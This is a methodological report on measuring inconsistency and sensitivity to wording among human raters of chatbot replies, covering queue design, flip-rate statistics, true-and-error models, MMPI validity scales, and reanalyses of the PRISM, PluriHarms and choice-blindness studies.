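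Each queue now has 420 positions. The designer could put the first showings at random between positions 21 and 220 and bring each item back 150 to 200 positions later. At a minute per rating, the two showings would be roughly two and a half to three hours apart, or longer if the rater stops for the night. No study has shown that 150 is the right number, and the TREC data don't establish one, because the average distance between consistent pairs ranged from 32 to 207 documents, depending on the collection. The reason to use 150 to 200 is that it leaves a few hours between showings and still fits in the queue.

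The 400 pairs are less informative if they come from only a few items, because one strange item can then decide the result. In one TREC collection, a single topic had more than 4,800 duplicate pairs, while all the others together supplied 809 to the analysis. Scholer and colleagues removed that topic because it would have dominated the average. The loss of information is easy to estimate. If each item supplies m pairs, and flips on the same item have a correlation of ρ, then n pairs are worth about

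n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 400 reframed duplicates from 100 items are worth about 308 independent pairs. The same number from 10 items, each judged by 40 raters, would be worth about 82. (Pairs from the same rater are also correlated, which lowers both figures.) Using 400 items, with one pair of each kind per item, would be better still, but someone would have to write and check 400 rewordings, and no item could appear in all four sequences. A hundred is a reasonable compromise. If only four raters see each item, 200 items with one rater per sequence will also work.

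The share of the queue to use for duplicates depends on what the team wants to know. projoint, a software package that corrects survey results with the method of Clayton and colleagues, needs just one repeated task per respondent, which is enough to estimate average reliability in a survey of thousands. With 40 raters, one repeat each would give 40 pairs, and an observed flip rate of 25% would have a 95% interval of about 12% to 38%. With 400 independent pairs, the interval would be about 21% to 29%. Doubling the duplicates to 10% of the work would narrow it by a further 30%, but raters would also be more likely to notice them. Klie and colleagues point out that a project with a limited budget has to weigh checks against labeling more items.

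Even 10 pairs of the same kind are too few to judge one rater. Someone whose true flip rate is 20% has an 11% chance of showing no flips at all and a 12% chance of showing four or more. A team that wants to assess individuals needs many more pairs from each rater, perhaps collected over several months.

### What should raters know about the checks?

Raters have a reasonable interest in knowing whether they are being tested and what the results may lead to. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), the wine competition's organizers planned to reduce the number of wines per day, which could reach 150 or more, to as few as 75 so that judges would be less tired. They were also using the data "to weed out" judges who were inconsistent year after year.

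A rater who knows too much about the check can easily defeat it by writing down her scores, or by choosing the middle of the scale whenever an item looks familiar. A bonus for consistency would encourage this. Klie and colleagues advise projects that pay for performance to announce the rules beforehand and keep to them, and they warn that people may game the target at the expense of quality. In their first study, Bogliacino and colleagues paid ten points for a consistent choice and one for an inconsistent choice. This suited their purpose, because they wanted to see whether the page interfered when people tried to follow their stated values. In a rating queue, the same bonus would reward a rater for repeating an answer that the first wording had swayed.

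A sensible notice would tell raters that some items return, that the team uses them to test the task, and that they should judge each item as it stands without trying to match an earlier answer. It needn't mention rewording or identify the items. The team can explain those details once the queue is finished, when it asks raters whether the two versions deserved the same answer. If the results could affect anyone's pay or future work, raters should know that before they start. The notice may make raters more watchful and so reduce flips somewhat, but this seems acceptable, particularly as it applies to both kinds of duplicate.

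### When to add raters who see only one wording

Raters' first answers in the 40-rater queue already provide a between-subjects comparison, so many projects won't need another group. But by the time a rater first answers the last of her 20 selected items, she has probably seen both wordings of several others. This hardly matters if the change restates a survival rate in one prompt, but it matters more if the question itself changes. A rater who has seen "Which answer is worse?" a few times may start looking for faults even when the question is "Which answer is better?"

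To check whether the mixed queue changes the ratings, the designer can randomly assign some raters from the same pool to a queue that has only the usual wording and no duplicates. If their ratings of the 100 items differ from those the main group gave when it first saw the items in the usual wording, the mixed queue has had an effect. Ten extra judgments per item would add 1,000 ratings, about 6% of the original work. Spreading them over many raters, instead of having ten people judge all 100 items, reduces the influence of any one harsh rater. If other raters on the project are already judging these items in the usual way, the designer can use their ratings instead of collecting new ones, as long as raters were assigned to the two groups at random.

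A team considering a wording change for the whole project needs two separate groups of raters, one for each version. Raters who read the new question 400 times may get used to it or settle into a stricter standard, and the team can't detect either effect from a queue that includes the new question only occasionally.

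## How should the inconsistencies be scored?

Suppose the 40 raters in this queue mark each model reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and the designer expects the new wording to make them more critical. Together they judge 400 reworded duplicates and 400 exact repeats, and they contradict themselves on 120 of the reworded duplicates and 72 of the exact repeats. In 90 of the 120, the rater accepts the reply under the usual wording and rejects it under the new one, as predicted. In the other 30, the rater does the opposite.

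| Measure | Formula | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Flips ÷ pairs | 120 ÷ 400 = 30% | How many flips would have happened without any rewording |
| Excess flip rate | Flip rate on reframed duplicates − flip rate on exact repeats | 30% − 18% = 12 points | The direction of the flips |
| Net shift | (Predicted flips − opposite flips) ÷ pairs | (90 − 30) ÷ 400 = 15 points | Effects that go in opposite directions and cancel |

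If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval for the excess flip rate is about 6 to 18 percentage points, so rewording almost certainly added some flips.

McNemar's test asks whether the flips lean in one direction by more than chance would allow. It ignores the 280 consistent pairs and compares the predicted flips, b, with the opposite flips, c:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 30)² / 120 = 30

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If flips were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 90 to 30 would occur less than once in 10 million tries. The same calculation gives about 20 for LeBoeuf and Shafir's disease problem and only about 2 for their election problem, where the flips split more evenly.

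Wording can affect raters even when McNemar's statistic and the net shift are low. If the 120 flips had split evenly, with 60 in each direction, both measures would be zero, but the excess flip rate would still be 12 points. Some raters might have become stricter under the new wording and others more lenient.

### Separating error from sensitivity to wording

The excess flip rate isn't the share of judgments that depend on wording, because random errors hide some real differences as well as creating false ones. To estimate that share, treat errors as Clayton and colleagues did, as independent random swaps with the same chance, e, in every answer. For exact repeats, this gives:

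2e(1 − e) = 0.18, so e = 0.10

Now suppose that in a share s of the reframed duplicates, the rater's opinion really does depend on the wording. These pairs show a conflict unless exactly one answer is an error, which means they conflict 82% of the time. The remaining pairs conflict 18% of the time, like exact repeats. Together they have to produce the observed 30%:

0.82s + 0.18(1 − s) = 0.30

s = (0.30 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 0.1875

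Answers depend on the wording in about 19% of the pairs (75 of 400). If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 11% to 27%.

About 61 of the 120 flips come from the 75 wording-dependent pairs, and the other 14 or so of those pairs look consistent. The remaining 59 or so flips come from raters whose opinion never changed, so any single flip has only about an even chance of reflecting a judgment that the wording altered.

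The direction of the flips fits this account. If all 75 wording-dependent pairs lean the predicted way, the model gives 90 predicted flips and 30 opposite ones, exactly as observed. Random error accounts for almost all of the 30, so there is no sign that the new wording made anyone more lenient.

This also explains why the net shift can be larger than the excess flip rate. Errors reduce both, but by different amounts. When every wording-dependent pair leans the same way:

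net shift = s(1 − 2e) = 0.1875 × 0.80 = 0.15

excess flip rate = s(1 − 2e)² = 0.1875 × 0.64 = 0.12

### What happens when the assumptions fail?

The estimate of 19% assumes that errors are equally likely in both wordings and on all items, that an error in one answer doesn't make an error in the other more likely, and that raters don't remember their first answer. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true. The table holds the observed flip rates at 30% and 18% and shows what s would be under other assumptions.

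| What really happened | True s | The estimate of 19% is |
|---|---|---|
| Raters copied a quarter of all second answers from memory | 31% | Too low |
| Raters copied some answers on exact repeats only, which would otherwise have flipped 22% of the time | 14% | Too high |
| The new wording had a 20% error rate, but the team repeated only the usual wording, with its 10% rate | 8% | Too high |
| Wording mattered only on the hardest 40% of pairs, where exact repeats flipped 30% of the time, against 10% elsewhere | 30% | Too low |

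In the first row, raters answering afresh would have flipped on 40% of the reframed duplicates and 24% of the exact repeats. Copying earlier answers reduces both rates by the same proportion, which also shrinks the gap between them. Subtracting the exact-repeat rate therefore doesn't remove the effect of memory.

The third row shows why half of the exact repeats in the queue use the new wording. With an equal split, the flip rate on exact repeats is below the right baseline by only the square of the difference between the two error rates. If the error rates differ by 10 percentage points, the shortfall is one percentage point, and s would be about 18% instead of 19%.

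A rater can also make the same error twice, such as misreading a confusing phrase in the new wording each time she sees it. Her ratings then match when the wording is repeated exactly but flip when only one version contains the phrase, which raises s. Whether this counts as a bias depends on the purpose, because the phrase changed her rating but not her opinion of the reply.

### Birnbaum's true-and-error models

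The calculation above is a simple version of what psychologists call a true-and-error model. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) traces the idea to a 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who wanted to know how many contradictions to expect from error alone when people evaluate lotteries in two ways. A later version assumed the same error rate for every problem, and researchers used it to justify comparing choices with McNemar's test of correlated proportions.

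Birnbaum thinks an equal error rate is too strong an assumption. Suppose raters privately find 80% of the replies acceptable under either wording, but make errors 5% of the time with the usual wording and 25% of the time with the new one. They would accept 77% of replies under the usual wording and 65% under the new one. McNemar's test could easily detect this 12-point net shift, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

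Exact repeats would reveal the problem, because raters would flip on 9.5% of those in the usual wording and 37.5% of those in the new one. The designer should therefore report the flip rate for each wording separately. If the 72 flips in the example split evenly, 36 for each wording, that rules out a difference in error rates this large.

The problem is more awkward if errors depend on the rater's opinion as well as the wording. Suppose half the raters have a favorable opinion of a reply. Under the usual wording, they never make errors, while the other raters mistakenly accept the reply 23.5% of the time. Under the new wording, raters with a favorable opinion mistakenly reject the reply 23.5% of the time, and the others never make errors. Answers to exact repeats would flip 18% of the time under either wording, but switching from the usual wording to the new one would lower the acceptance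 rate by 23.5 points.

*TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) presents a program that separates true differences in preference between two versions of a problem from errors in answering. Each person answers both versions twice, which gives 16 possible patterns of four answers. The program uses the frequency of each pattern to estimate the share of people with each combination of true preferences, along with up to four error rates, one for each preference in each version. The researcher can then set the share of people whose true preferences differ between versions to zero and check whether errors alone explain the data.

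The main example uses two choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, anyone who takes the safer gamble in one should take it in the other. Of 107 people, 43 took the riskier gamble in the first problem and the safer one in the second both times they faced the pair. The best model using errors alone predicted 21 such people, even with four error rates. A model with real conflicts in preference and one error rate per problem predicted 41. It estimated that 65% of people had this particular conflict, with a 95% interval from 53% to 76%.

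These data also test the shortcut formula for s. People gave different answers to the two problems 61% of the time and to the same problem 20% of the time, so s = (0.61 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20), or about 69%. The full model gives 68% when it includes the few people with the opposite conflict. This agreement supports the shortcut, but the error rates for the two problems were nearly equal, which is when the shortcut works best.

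Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca also reanalyze an experiment that is closer to a rewording test than the two gambling problems, which are not reworded versions of each other. In it, 200 people chose between two lotteries that appeared in two forms. One form combined identical prizes, such as an 11% chance of $1 million, and the other listed them separately, as a 10% chance and a 1% chance. People's preferences appeared to depend on the form even when the model allowed four error rates.

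The 40-rater queue can't support the full model because each rater sees an item only twice. The designer could instead give each rater 10 items four times, twice in each wording. This would add 30 ratings per person instead of 20, and the extra repetition would make the items easier to recognize. Experiments in this tradition often repeat items this much. In Birnbaum's *Dominance and transitivity* (2023), 220 people judged every problem four times.

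For many rating projects, the full model isn't worth the effort, because an error that favors approval under one wording and disapproval under another changes the training labels just as a change of opinion would. The full model is useful when a team needs to know whether raters are misreading a question or being persuaded by it.

### Scores on a scale

When raters give scores instead of choices, the designer first converts any reversed scales. For each pair, she then calculates the difference, d, as the score under the new wording minus the score under the usual wording. With n pairs:

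mean signed difference = (sum of d) / n

mean absolute difference = (sum of |d|) / n

If the new wording lowers every score by one point, the mean signed difference is −1 and the mean absolute difference is 1. If it lowers half the scores and raises the other half by one point each, the mean signed difference is 0, but the mean absolute difference is still 1. The signed difference corresponds to the net shift, and the absolute difference to the flip rate.

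Like the flip rate, the mean absolute difference needs a baseline from exact repeats, because random variation alone makes it greater than zero. Suppose each score is normally distributed around the rater's true opinion, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Two scores for the same item will then differ by 0.56 points on average. A rewording that lowers every score by 0.3 points raises this figure only to about 0.61, while the mean signed difference shows the full 0.3. A team that tracks only absolute differences could easily miss a small bias that affects everyone.

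Neither measure shows whether a rater is using the scale properly. Someone who gives every answer a 3 will have a difference of zero on every pair.

Some researchers count a score difference as a flip when it reaches a threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues used 15 points on a 100-point scale, about one standard deviation of the changes within a rater's scores. A flip rate is easy to explain, but this threshold treats a 14-point difference as consistent and a 15-point difference as inconsistent, and it gives a 15-point difference the same weight as a 90-point one. The designer should choose the threshold before seeing the results and report the mean differences alongside the flip rate.

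How a team averages can matter even more. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 20% of all pairs of similar items were inconsistent, but the median rater's rate was 56%. This may be because raters contributed different numbers of pairs, so those with many consistent pairs dominated the overall figure. The 40-rater queue avoids this by giving every rater 10 pairs of each kind.

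### Agreement beyond chance

Annotation projects often report agreement as a coefficient that allows for lucky matches. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, defines as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label appears. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers normally use it to compare two raters, but it works equally well for one rater's first and second answers.

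Kappa depends on how common each label is, which makes it hard to compare across projects. With the 10% error rate in the example, raters agree with themselves on 82% of exact repeats. If half the replies are truly acceptable to them, P_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.64. If 90% are acceptable, P_e rises to about 0.70 and kappa falls to 0.39, even though the raters' error rate is the same. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, that tends to be more stable when one label dominates. Here it would rise from 0.64 to 0.74.

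Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a rating scale, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing ratings and several types of scale. For continuous scores, the intraclass correlation gives the share of variation that comes from real differences between items. An ordinary correlation is unsuitable because it ignores constant differences. If a new wording lowers every score by exactly one point, the correlation between the two versions is still 1.

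A coefficient is useful for comparison with published work that reports the same coefficient. The flip rates and the signed difference are easier to interpret when the question is whether wording matters. James advises reporting a confidence interval with any agreement figure, which is especially important here because the excess flip rate combines the sampling error of two estimates.

### Allowing for shared raters and items

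The intervals and tests so far treat the 400 pairs as independent, although many share a rater or an item. If flips on the same item have a correlation of 0.1, as the previous section assumed, McNemar's statistic falls from 30 to about 23. That is still far above 3.84, but a weaker result might no longer be significant after this correction.

A mixed-effects model handles raters and items together. It estimates an average effect while letting each rater and each item depart from it:

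ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + βR + u_rater + v_item + w_item R

P is the probability that a pair flips, and R is 1 for a reframed duplicate and 0 for an exact repeat. u_rater is high for raters who flip often, v_item is high for items on which people flip often, and w_item is how much more (or less) rewording affects an item than the average item. The model assumes that each of these three terms follows a normal distribution centered on zero, and estimates how widely each varies.

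The main result is β, the effect of rewording on the log-odds of a flip. If raters and items didn't vary, β would be ln[(0.30/0.70) / (0.18/0.82)], or about 0.67, meaning rewording roughly doubles the odds of a flip. Most readers will understand this more easily if the team converts it back to flip rates. For numerical scores, the model is d = μ + u_rater + v_item + random error, where μ is the mean signed difference.

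Mixed-effects models also pull extreme estimates based on little data toward the average. This matters for items because each has only four reframed duplicates. If all 100 items were equally sensitive to wording, about eight would still flip in at least three of their four pairs by chance, and an editor who rewrote those eight would be changing items that are no more sensitive than the rest.

### Why one rater's score means little

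Suppose all 40 raters are identical, each with a 30% chance of flipping on any reframed duplicate. A rater with 10 pairs will flip on three of them on average, but has a 4.7% chance of flipping on six or more. If the team flags everyone with six or more flips, it should expect to flag about two of the 40 raters, and has an 86% chance of flagging at least one. It should also expect about one rater to have no flips, and might praise her for being consistent.

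The rule also misses raters who really are worse than the others. A rater who flips half the time has only a 38% chance of reaching six flips in 10 pairs.

Subtracting each rater's flips on exact repeats makes the score even noisier because it adds a second noisy count. In the example, 35% of raters would flip at least as often on exact repeats as on reframed duplicates, even though rewording affects all of them equally.

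Real raters differ in consistency, but perhaps less than their scores do. In Abercrombie and colleagues' two-week experiment, raters agreed with their own earlier labels between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points across raters. With 200 items each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. That leaves a standard deviation of about 3 points for the real differences between raters, a rough estimate from 16 people.

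The reliability of a rater's score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between raters:

reliability = σ² / (σ² + p(1 − p)/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the raters' true rates, p is the average rate and n is the number of pairs per rater. For Abercrombie and colleagues' raters, the reliability was about 0.48 with 200 pairs each. With 10 pairs it would have been about 0.04, and reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individuals, would have taken roughly 860.

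If the 40 raters differ by the same small amount, the best estimate of the flip rate for someone who flips on six of her 10 pairs is about 31%, barely above the average of 30%. If their true rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 80 pairs each would give a reliability of 0.80. The team can check which case is closer by looking at the spread of flip counts. With 10 pairs each, identical raters would have flip counts with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a much larger spread would suggest real differences.

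Fitting a true-and-error model to one person does not solve the problem. *Individual true and error model* notes that accurate analysis of individuals requires a lot of data, often from several sessions of an hour or more.

Noisy scores also make it hard to find out what kind of person is susceptible to wording. LeBoeuf and Shafir found almost no correlation (0.02) between the personal framing score and need for cognition, but with such a noisy score, even a substantial relationship with people's true susceptibility would have looked small. In Ghafouri and colleagues' hierarchical mixed-effects model, raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of their inconsistency. This is a good reason not to screen applicants by such traits, though we would also expect weak prediction if the measure of inconsistency were mostly noise.

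### How the MMPI separates two kinds of inconsistency

Psychologists have long used pairs of related items to judge whether a person's answers are usable. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long true-or-false questionnaire that assesses personality and mental health problems. University of Minnesota Press' *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015) describes two of its checks.

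The Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) detects random answering. It uses 47 pairs of items, some similar in content and some opposite, and counts inconsistent answers. The True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) detects a habit of answering "true" or "false" regardless of an item's content. It uses 20 pairs with opposite content, so giving the same answer to both items is a contradiction.

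Suppose someone answers 20 pairs of opposite items by tossing a coin for each item. On average, she will answer "true" to both items in five pairs and "false" to both in another five, so the contradictions balance. Someone who answers "true" to everything will contradict herself on all 20 pairs, always in the same direction. Counting contradictions shows that both people are inconsistent, but the difference between the number of pairs answered "true" twice and the number answered "false" twice shows which one tends to agree. These two measures correspond to flip rate and net shift, applied to one person.

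The VRIN and TRIN scales both convert the count of inconsistencies to a score on which 50 is average and 10 points is about one standard deviation. A VRIN score above 80 means the whole profile can't be interpreted, and a TRIN score above 80 indicates a fixed habit of answering "true" or "false" regardless of the item. These cutoffs are about three standard deviations above average, so they flag far fewer raters than a top-5% cutoff would. They allow for some ordinary inconsistency because paired items are related but not always logically equivalent.

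A high inconsistency score doesn't necessarily mean the person was careless. University of Minnesota Press lists reading difficulties, poor comprehension and confusion among the causes of random answering. It also treats a VRIN score below 40 as a possible sign of hypervigilance. In a rating queue, unusual consistency might similarly come from a rater who is watching for duplicates and copying her earlier answers.

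Both scales are still in use. Pearson's *MMPI-3 Scales* lists them for the current version of the questionnaire, along with a combined inconsistency scale. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance*, a study of medical and psychiatric patients, excluded anyone with an invalid score on either scale.

A rating team could borrow the method by asking "Is this reply acceptable?" at one showing and "Is this reply unacceptable?" at the other. Two yeses or two noes would be a contradiction, and more double yeses than double noes would suggest a habit of agreeing. The team would still need far more than 10 pairs per rater. It would also need its own cutoffs, because the MMPI's cutoffs come from people describing themselves, who have a much firmer basis for their answers than someone judging an unfamiliar chatbot reply.

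## What have consistency checks found in human feedback data?

The simplest checks repeat items word for word. In their two-week experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 English texts from each of four labeling tasks. Researchers usually consider two of these subjective: deciding whether a text is offensive, and whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective. The other two supposedly have right answers. In the entailment task, raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decide whether an expression refers to something.

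| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% agreement | 68.3% agreement |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| **All four** | **74.2%** | **66.7%** |

Raters changed their own labels on about 26% of items and disagreed with other raters about 33% of the time. Even allowing for the deliberately difficult texts, a developer who treated every disagreement between these raters as a difference of opinion would often be wrong.

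The gap between the two columns measures how much raters consistently differ from one another. It was widest for entailment, at 14 points, and about 6 points for offensive language and sentiment. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected the opposite, with raters holding more stable personal views in the subjective tasks.

They also hoped the two kinds of agreement would help explain why people disagree. If raters keep their own labels but differ from each other, they may hold different opinions. If they also change their own labels, the text may be ambiguous. To test this, two researchers classified each item as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. The two researchers often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment but only 0.02 for anaphora, and their final classifications had no significant relationship with the raters' consistency. It is evidently hard to tell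 from an item why a rater was inconsistent.

### Similar prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed to include reworded duplicates, so the researchers searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated.

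One analysis of PRISM and PluriHarms used embeddings to find pairs of similar items scored by the same rater. It kept pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where the threshold was lower because no rater had seen the same prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | Mean difference between scores |
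|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 points |

Neither overall rate measures how often raters judge equivalent items inconsistently. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the rater may have given different scores because one reply was better.

The problem in PluriHarms is that the 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected raters to find one prompt more harmful. For example, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and its partner asks for a more graphic account with injuries. A rater who scores the second prompt 20 points higher has done what the researchers expected, but still counts toward the 240. The detailed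 results show about 106 expected differences of this kind, or 44% of the total. (The main text defines the categories for these four pairs differently from the appendix, but its definitions would imply at least 368 inconsistent pairs instead of 240.)

The 15-point threshold also needs careful interpretation, because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in a rater's scores. If those changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, about 32% of them will exceed the threshold in either direction, however steady the raters are.

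The medians look even more worrying, especially in PRISM, where a typical rater reportedly gave conflicting scores to more than half of her pairs. In PluriHarms, the median is close to the overall rate, as expected when nearly everyone rated the same seven pairs. In PRISM, the median is almost three times the overall rate. Unequal numbers of pairs per rater could cause this gap, but a simpler explanation is that the two figures come from different sets of pairs. A robustness check in the appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent.

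The mean difference of 23.7 points also fits the larger set better. Inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, reply and model differed by 35 points on average. If that average held for all 136 inconsistent pairs, the mean for the 683 pairs could be no higher than about 19, even if every consistent pair differed by almost 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the larger set by prompt, so many of its pairs may contain different replies. The 56.4% is therefore poor evidence that the typical rater contradicts herself.

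### The same greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

The strongest evidence from PRISM is 44 pairs of conflicting scores for the same prompt, reply and model. One rater scored a polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find). Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into four categories.

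| Category | What they think happened | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real preference | 25 (57%) | Reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a preference on the spot | 14 (32%) | Neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstood the task or didn't read carefully | 4 (9%) | Reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
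| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cared about the issue but hadn't made up her mind | 1 (2%) | Reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The categories seem natural given these examples. Someone could reasonably find the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next, but it is hard to imagine why anyone would rate the same greeting 10 and then 100.

But Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories mainly by judging the content. They considered the type of exchange, the quality of the reply and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classed all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They take this as support for their categories, but it mostly follows from their assumption that people have no real preferences about greetings. Abercrombie and colleagues had difficulty with a similar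 classification, which is another reason for caution.

Carelessness could explain many of the same scores. Four of the nine published PRISM examples, spread across three categories, include a score of exactly 50, and a rater who wants to move on might choose the midpoint regardless of the content. The rater who scored "Hello" three times may also account for three of the 44 pairs, since three scores form three pairs.

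Some of the conflicts may not be mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues note that PRISM raters judged full conversations as they went along. One rater scored the same polite reply to a thank-you 100 in one conversation and 50 in another. Both scores could be fair if one conversation had been helpful and the other hadn't.

The 44 pairs show that people can give very different scores to the same exchange, but not how often this happens, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the pairs for being inconsistent. Calculating a flip rate would also require the number of identical pairs that received similar scores.

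### Are the equivalent prompts really equivalent?

The three pairs in PluriHarms that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent are the relevant ones for testing wording. In 47 of 281 cases (16.7%), a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two prompts | Mean harm rating, first and second prompt | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% of 100 raters |
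| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% of 90 raters |
| Overriding reactor controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% of 91 raters |

The first prompt in the reactor pair is a question about how to override the boron controls and quickly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The second is a request for a plan to maximize power output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

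Both requests are dangerous, and a score of 0 for either is very hard to defend. But maximizing power output sounds like an engineering goal, even if a reckless one, while rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms sounds more like sabotage. So a rater who scored the first prompt somewhat higher wouldn't necessarily be contradicting herself.

The other two pairs aren't strictly equivalent either. One app prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other leaves that condition out. For a different pair, about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues expected a prompt with an explicit safety purpose to seem less harmful than one without it. By the same reasoning, the app prompts shouldn't get equal scores. One Goldman Sachs prompt asks which degrees are common among senior executives, while the other asks where the chief executive studied,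 so they are equivalent only in that both are harmless.

A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent validation would help. An annotation team would probably have rewritten or dropped all three if judges had first looked for reasons someone might answer the two items in each pair differently.

The averages suggest that the difference in wording or meaning affected scores in the reactor pair. The second prompt scored 15 points lower, which is unlikely to be chance with 91 raters. Even if the changes in their scores had a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of the average change would be only about 4. In the app pair, almost as many raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the average moved by only one point because changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out, as they would with ordinary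 inconsistency.

PluriHarms had no exact repeats, so it can't separate ordinary inconsistency from sensitivity to wording. The identical exchanges in PRISM show that a score can move by much more than 30 points when nothing has changed. Some of the 16.7% is therefore probably random error, but we can't calculate how much. Ghafouri and colleagues separately found that removing inconsistent raters changes some majority harm labels, but that finding relies on how much ratings vary within a topic, so it doesn't provide this estimate either.

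They also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not the other. Two participants (about 13%) had at least one difference of 15 points or more.

These figures are hard to reconcile. An average shift of 17.7 points with a reported standard deviation of 11.5 implies shifts of about 26 and 10 points for the two pairs. But if only two people changed by 15 points or more, the larger shift could barely reach 25, even if both moved the full length of the scale and the other 13 each moved 14 points in the same direction. The survey is already too small to settle much, and this discrepancy weakens its evidence further.

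### Can raters notice their own conflicts?

A project might try to catch inconsistencies by showing raters their answers and asking them to confirm or explain them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when the answer they are shown isn't the one they gave. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of swaps when they happened.

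Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and asked each of them to choose the better reply in 20 pairs from a public preference dataset. After ten of the choices, Wu showed them one reply on a new page, described it as the one they had selected and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected. The page did not show the other reply or whether this one had been A or B.

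Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 trials (9%), and these objections came from 11 people. The explanations fell into four groups.

| What the participant wrote | Trials |
|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the reply they had chosen | 18 (9.0%) |
| Gave reasons that fit the reply they had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped reply | 42 (21.0%) |
| Gave vague praise that could fit either reply | 71 (35.5%) |

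In one example, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a reply that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page replaced it with a reply that wrongly described Lucifer himself as a planet, and the participant praised that reply as specific and accurate.

People probably did not lose track of their choice in all of the other 91% of trials. In 69 of them, the explanation matched the original choice, so the participant may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the page was showing the wrong reply, which probably missed some people who noticed and said nothing. In a questionnaire at the end, nine participants who had never objected described what had happened, bringing the number with some awareness of the swaps to 20 of 50. The clearest evidence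 of blindness is the 21% of trials in which people defended the reply they had rejected. Language models sorted the explanations, and Wu suggests that further human checks would strengthen the results.

A project that relied on participants to report errors would have missed most of the swaps, whatever the participants privately noticed. The explanation page appeared less than a second after the choice, but in an annotation queue the second version of an item may appear hours after the first, and the rater can't see her earlier answer. She can't be relied on to report a conflict, so a lack of complaints isn't a reliable sign that her answers are consistent.

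The results also cast doubt on the explanations raters give afterward. A rater asked to justify one of her two conflicting scores may invent a reason that fits whichever score she is shown. Wu cites earlier research in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, so showing a rater a choice she didn't make might even change what she prefers.

The experiment doesn't measure how often people would change their choices, because nobody judged the same pair twice. A participant who accepted the swapped reply might still have picked her original choice if she had seen both replies again. Wu leaves this repeat test to future work. Professional raters may notice more swaps than Wu's participants did, since many annotation platforms keep both replies on screen.

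### Repeated runs and changed designs with language models

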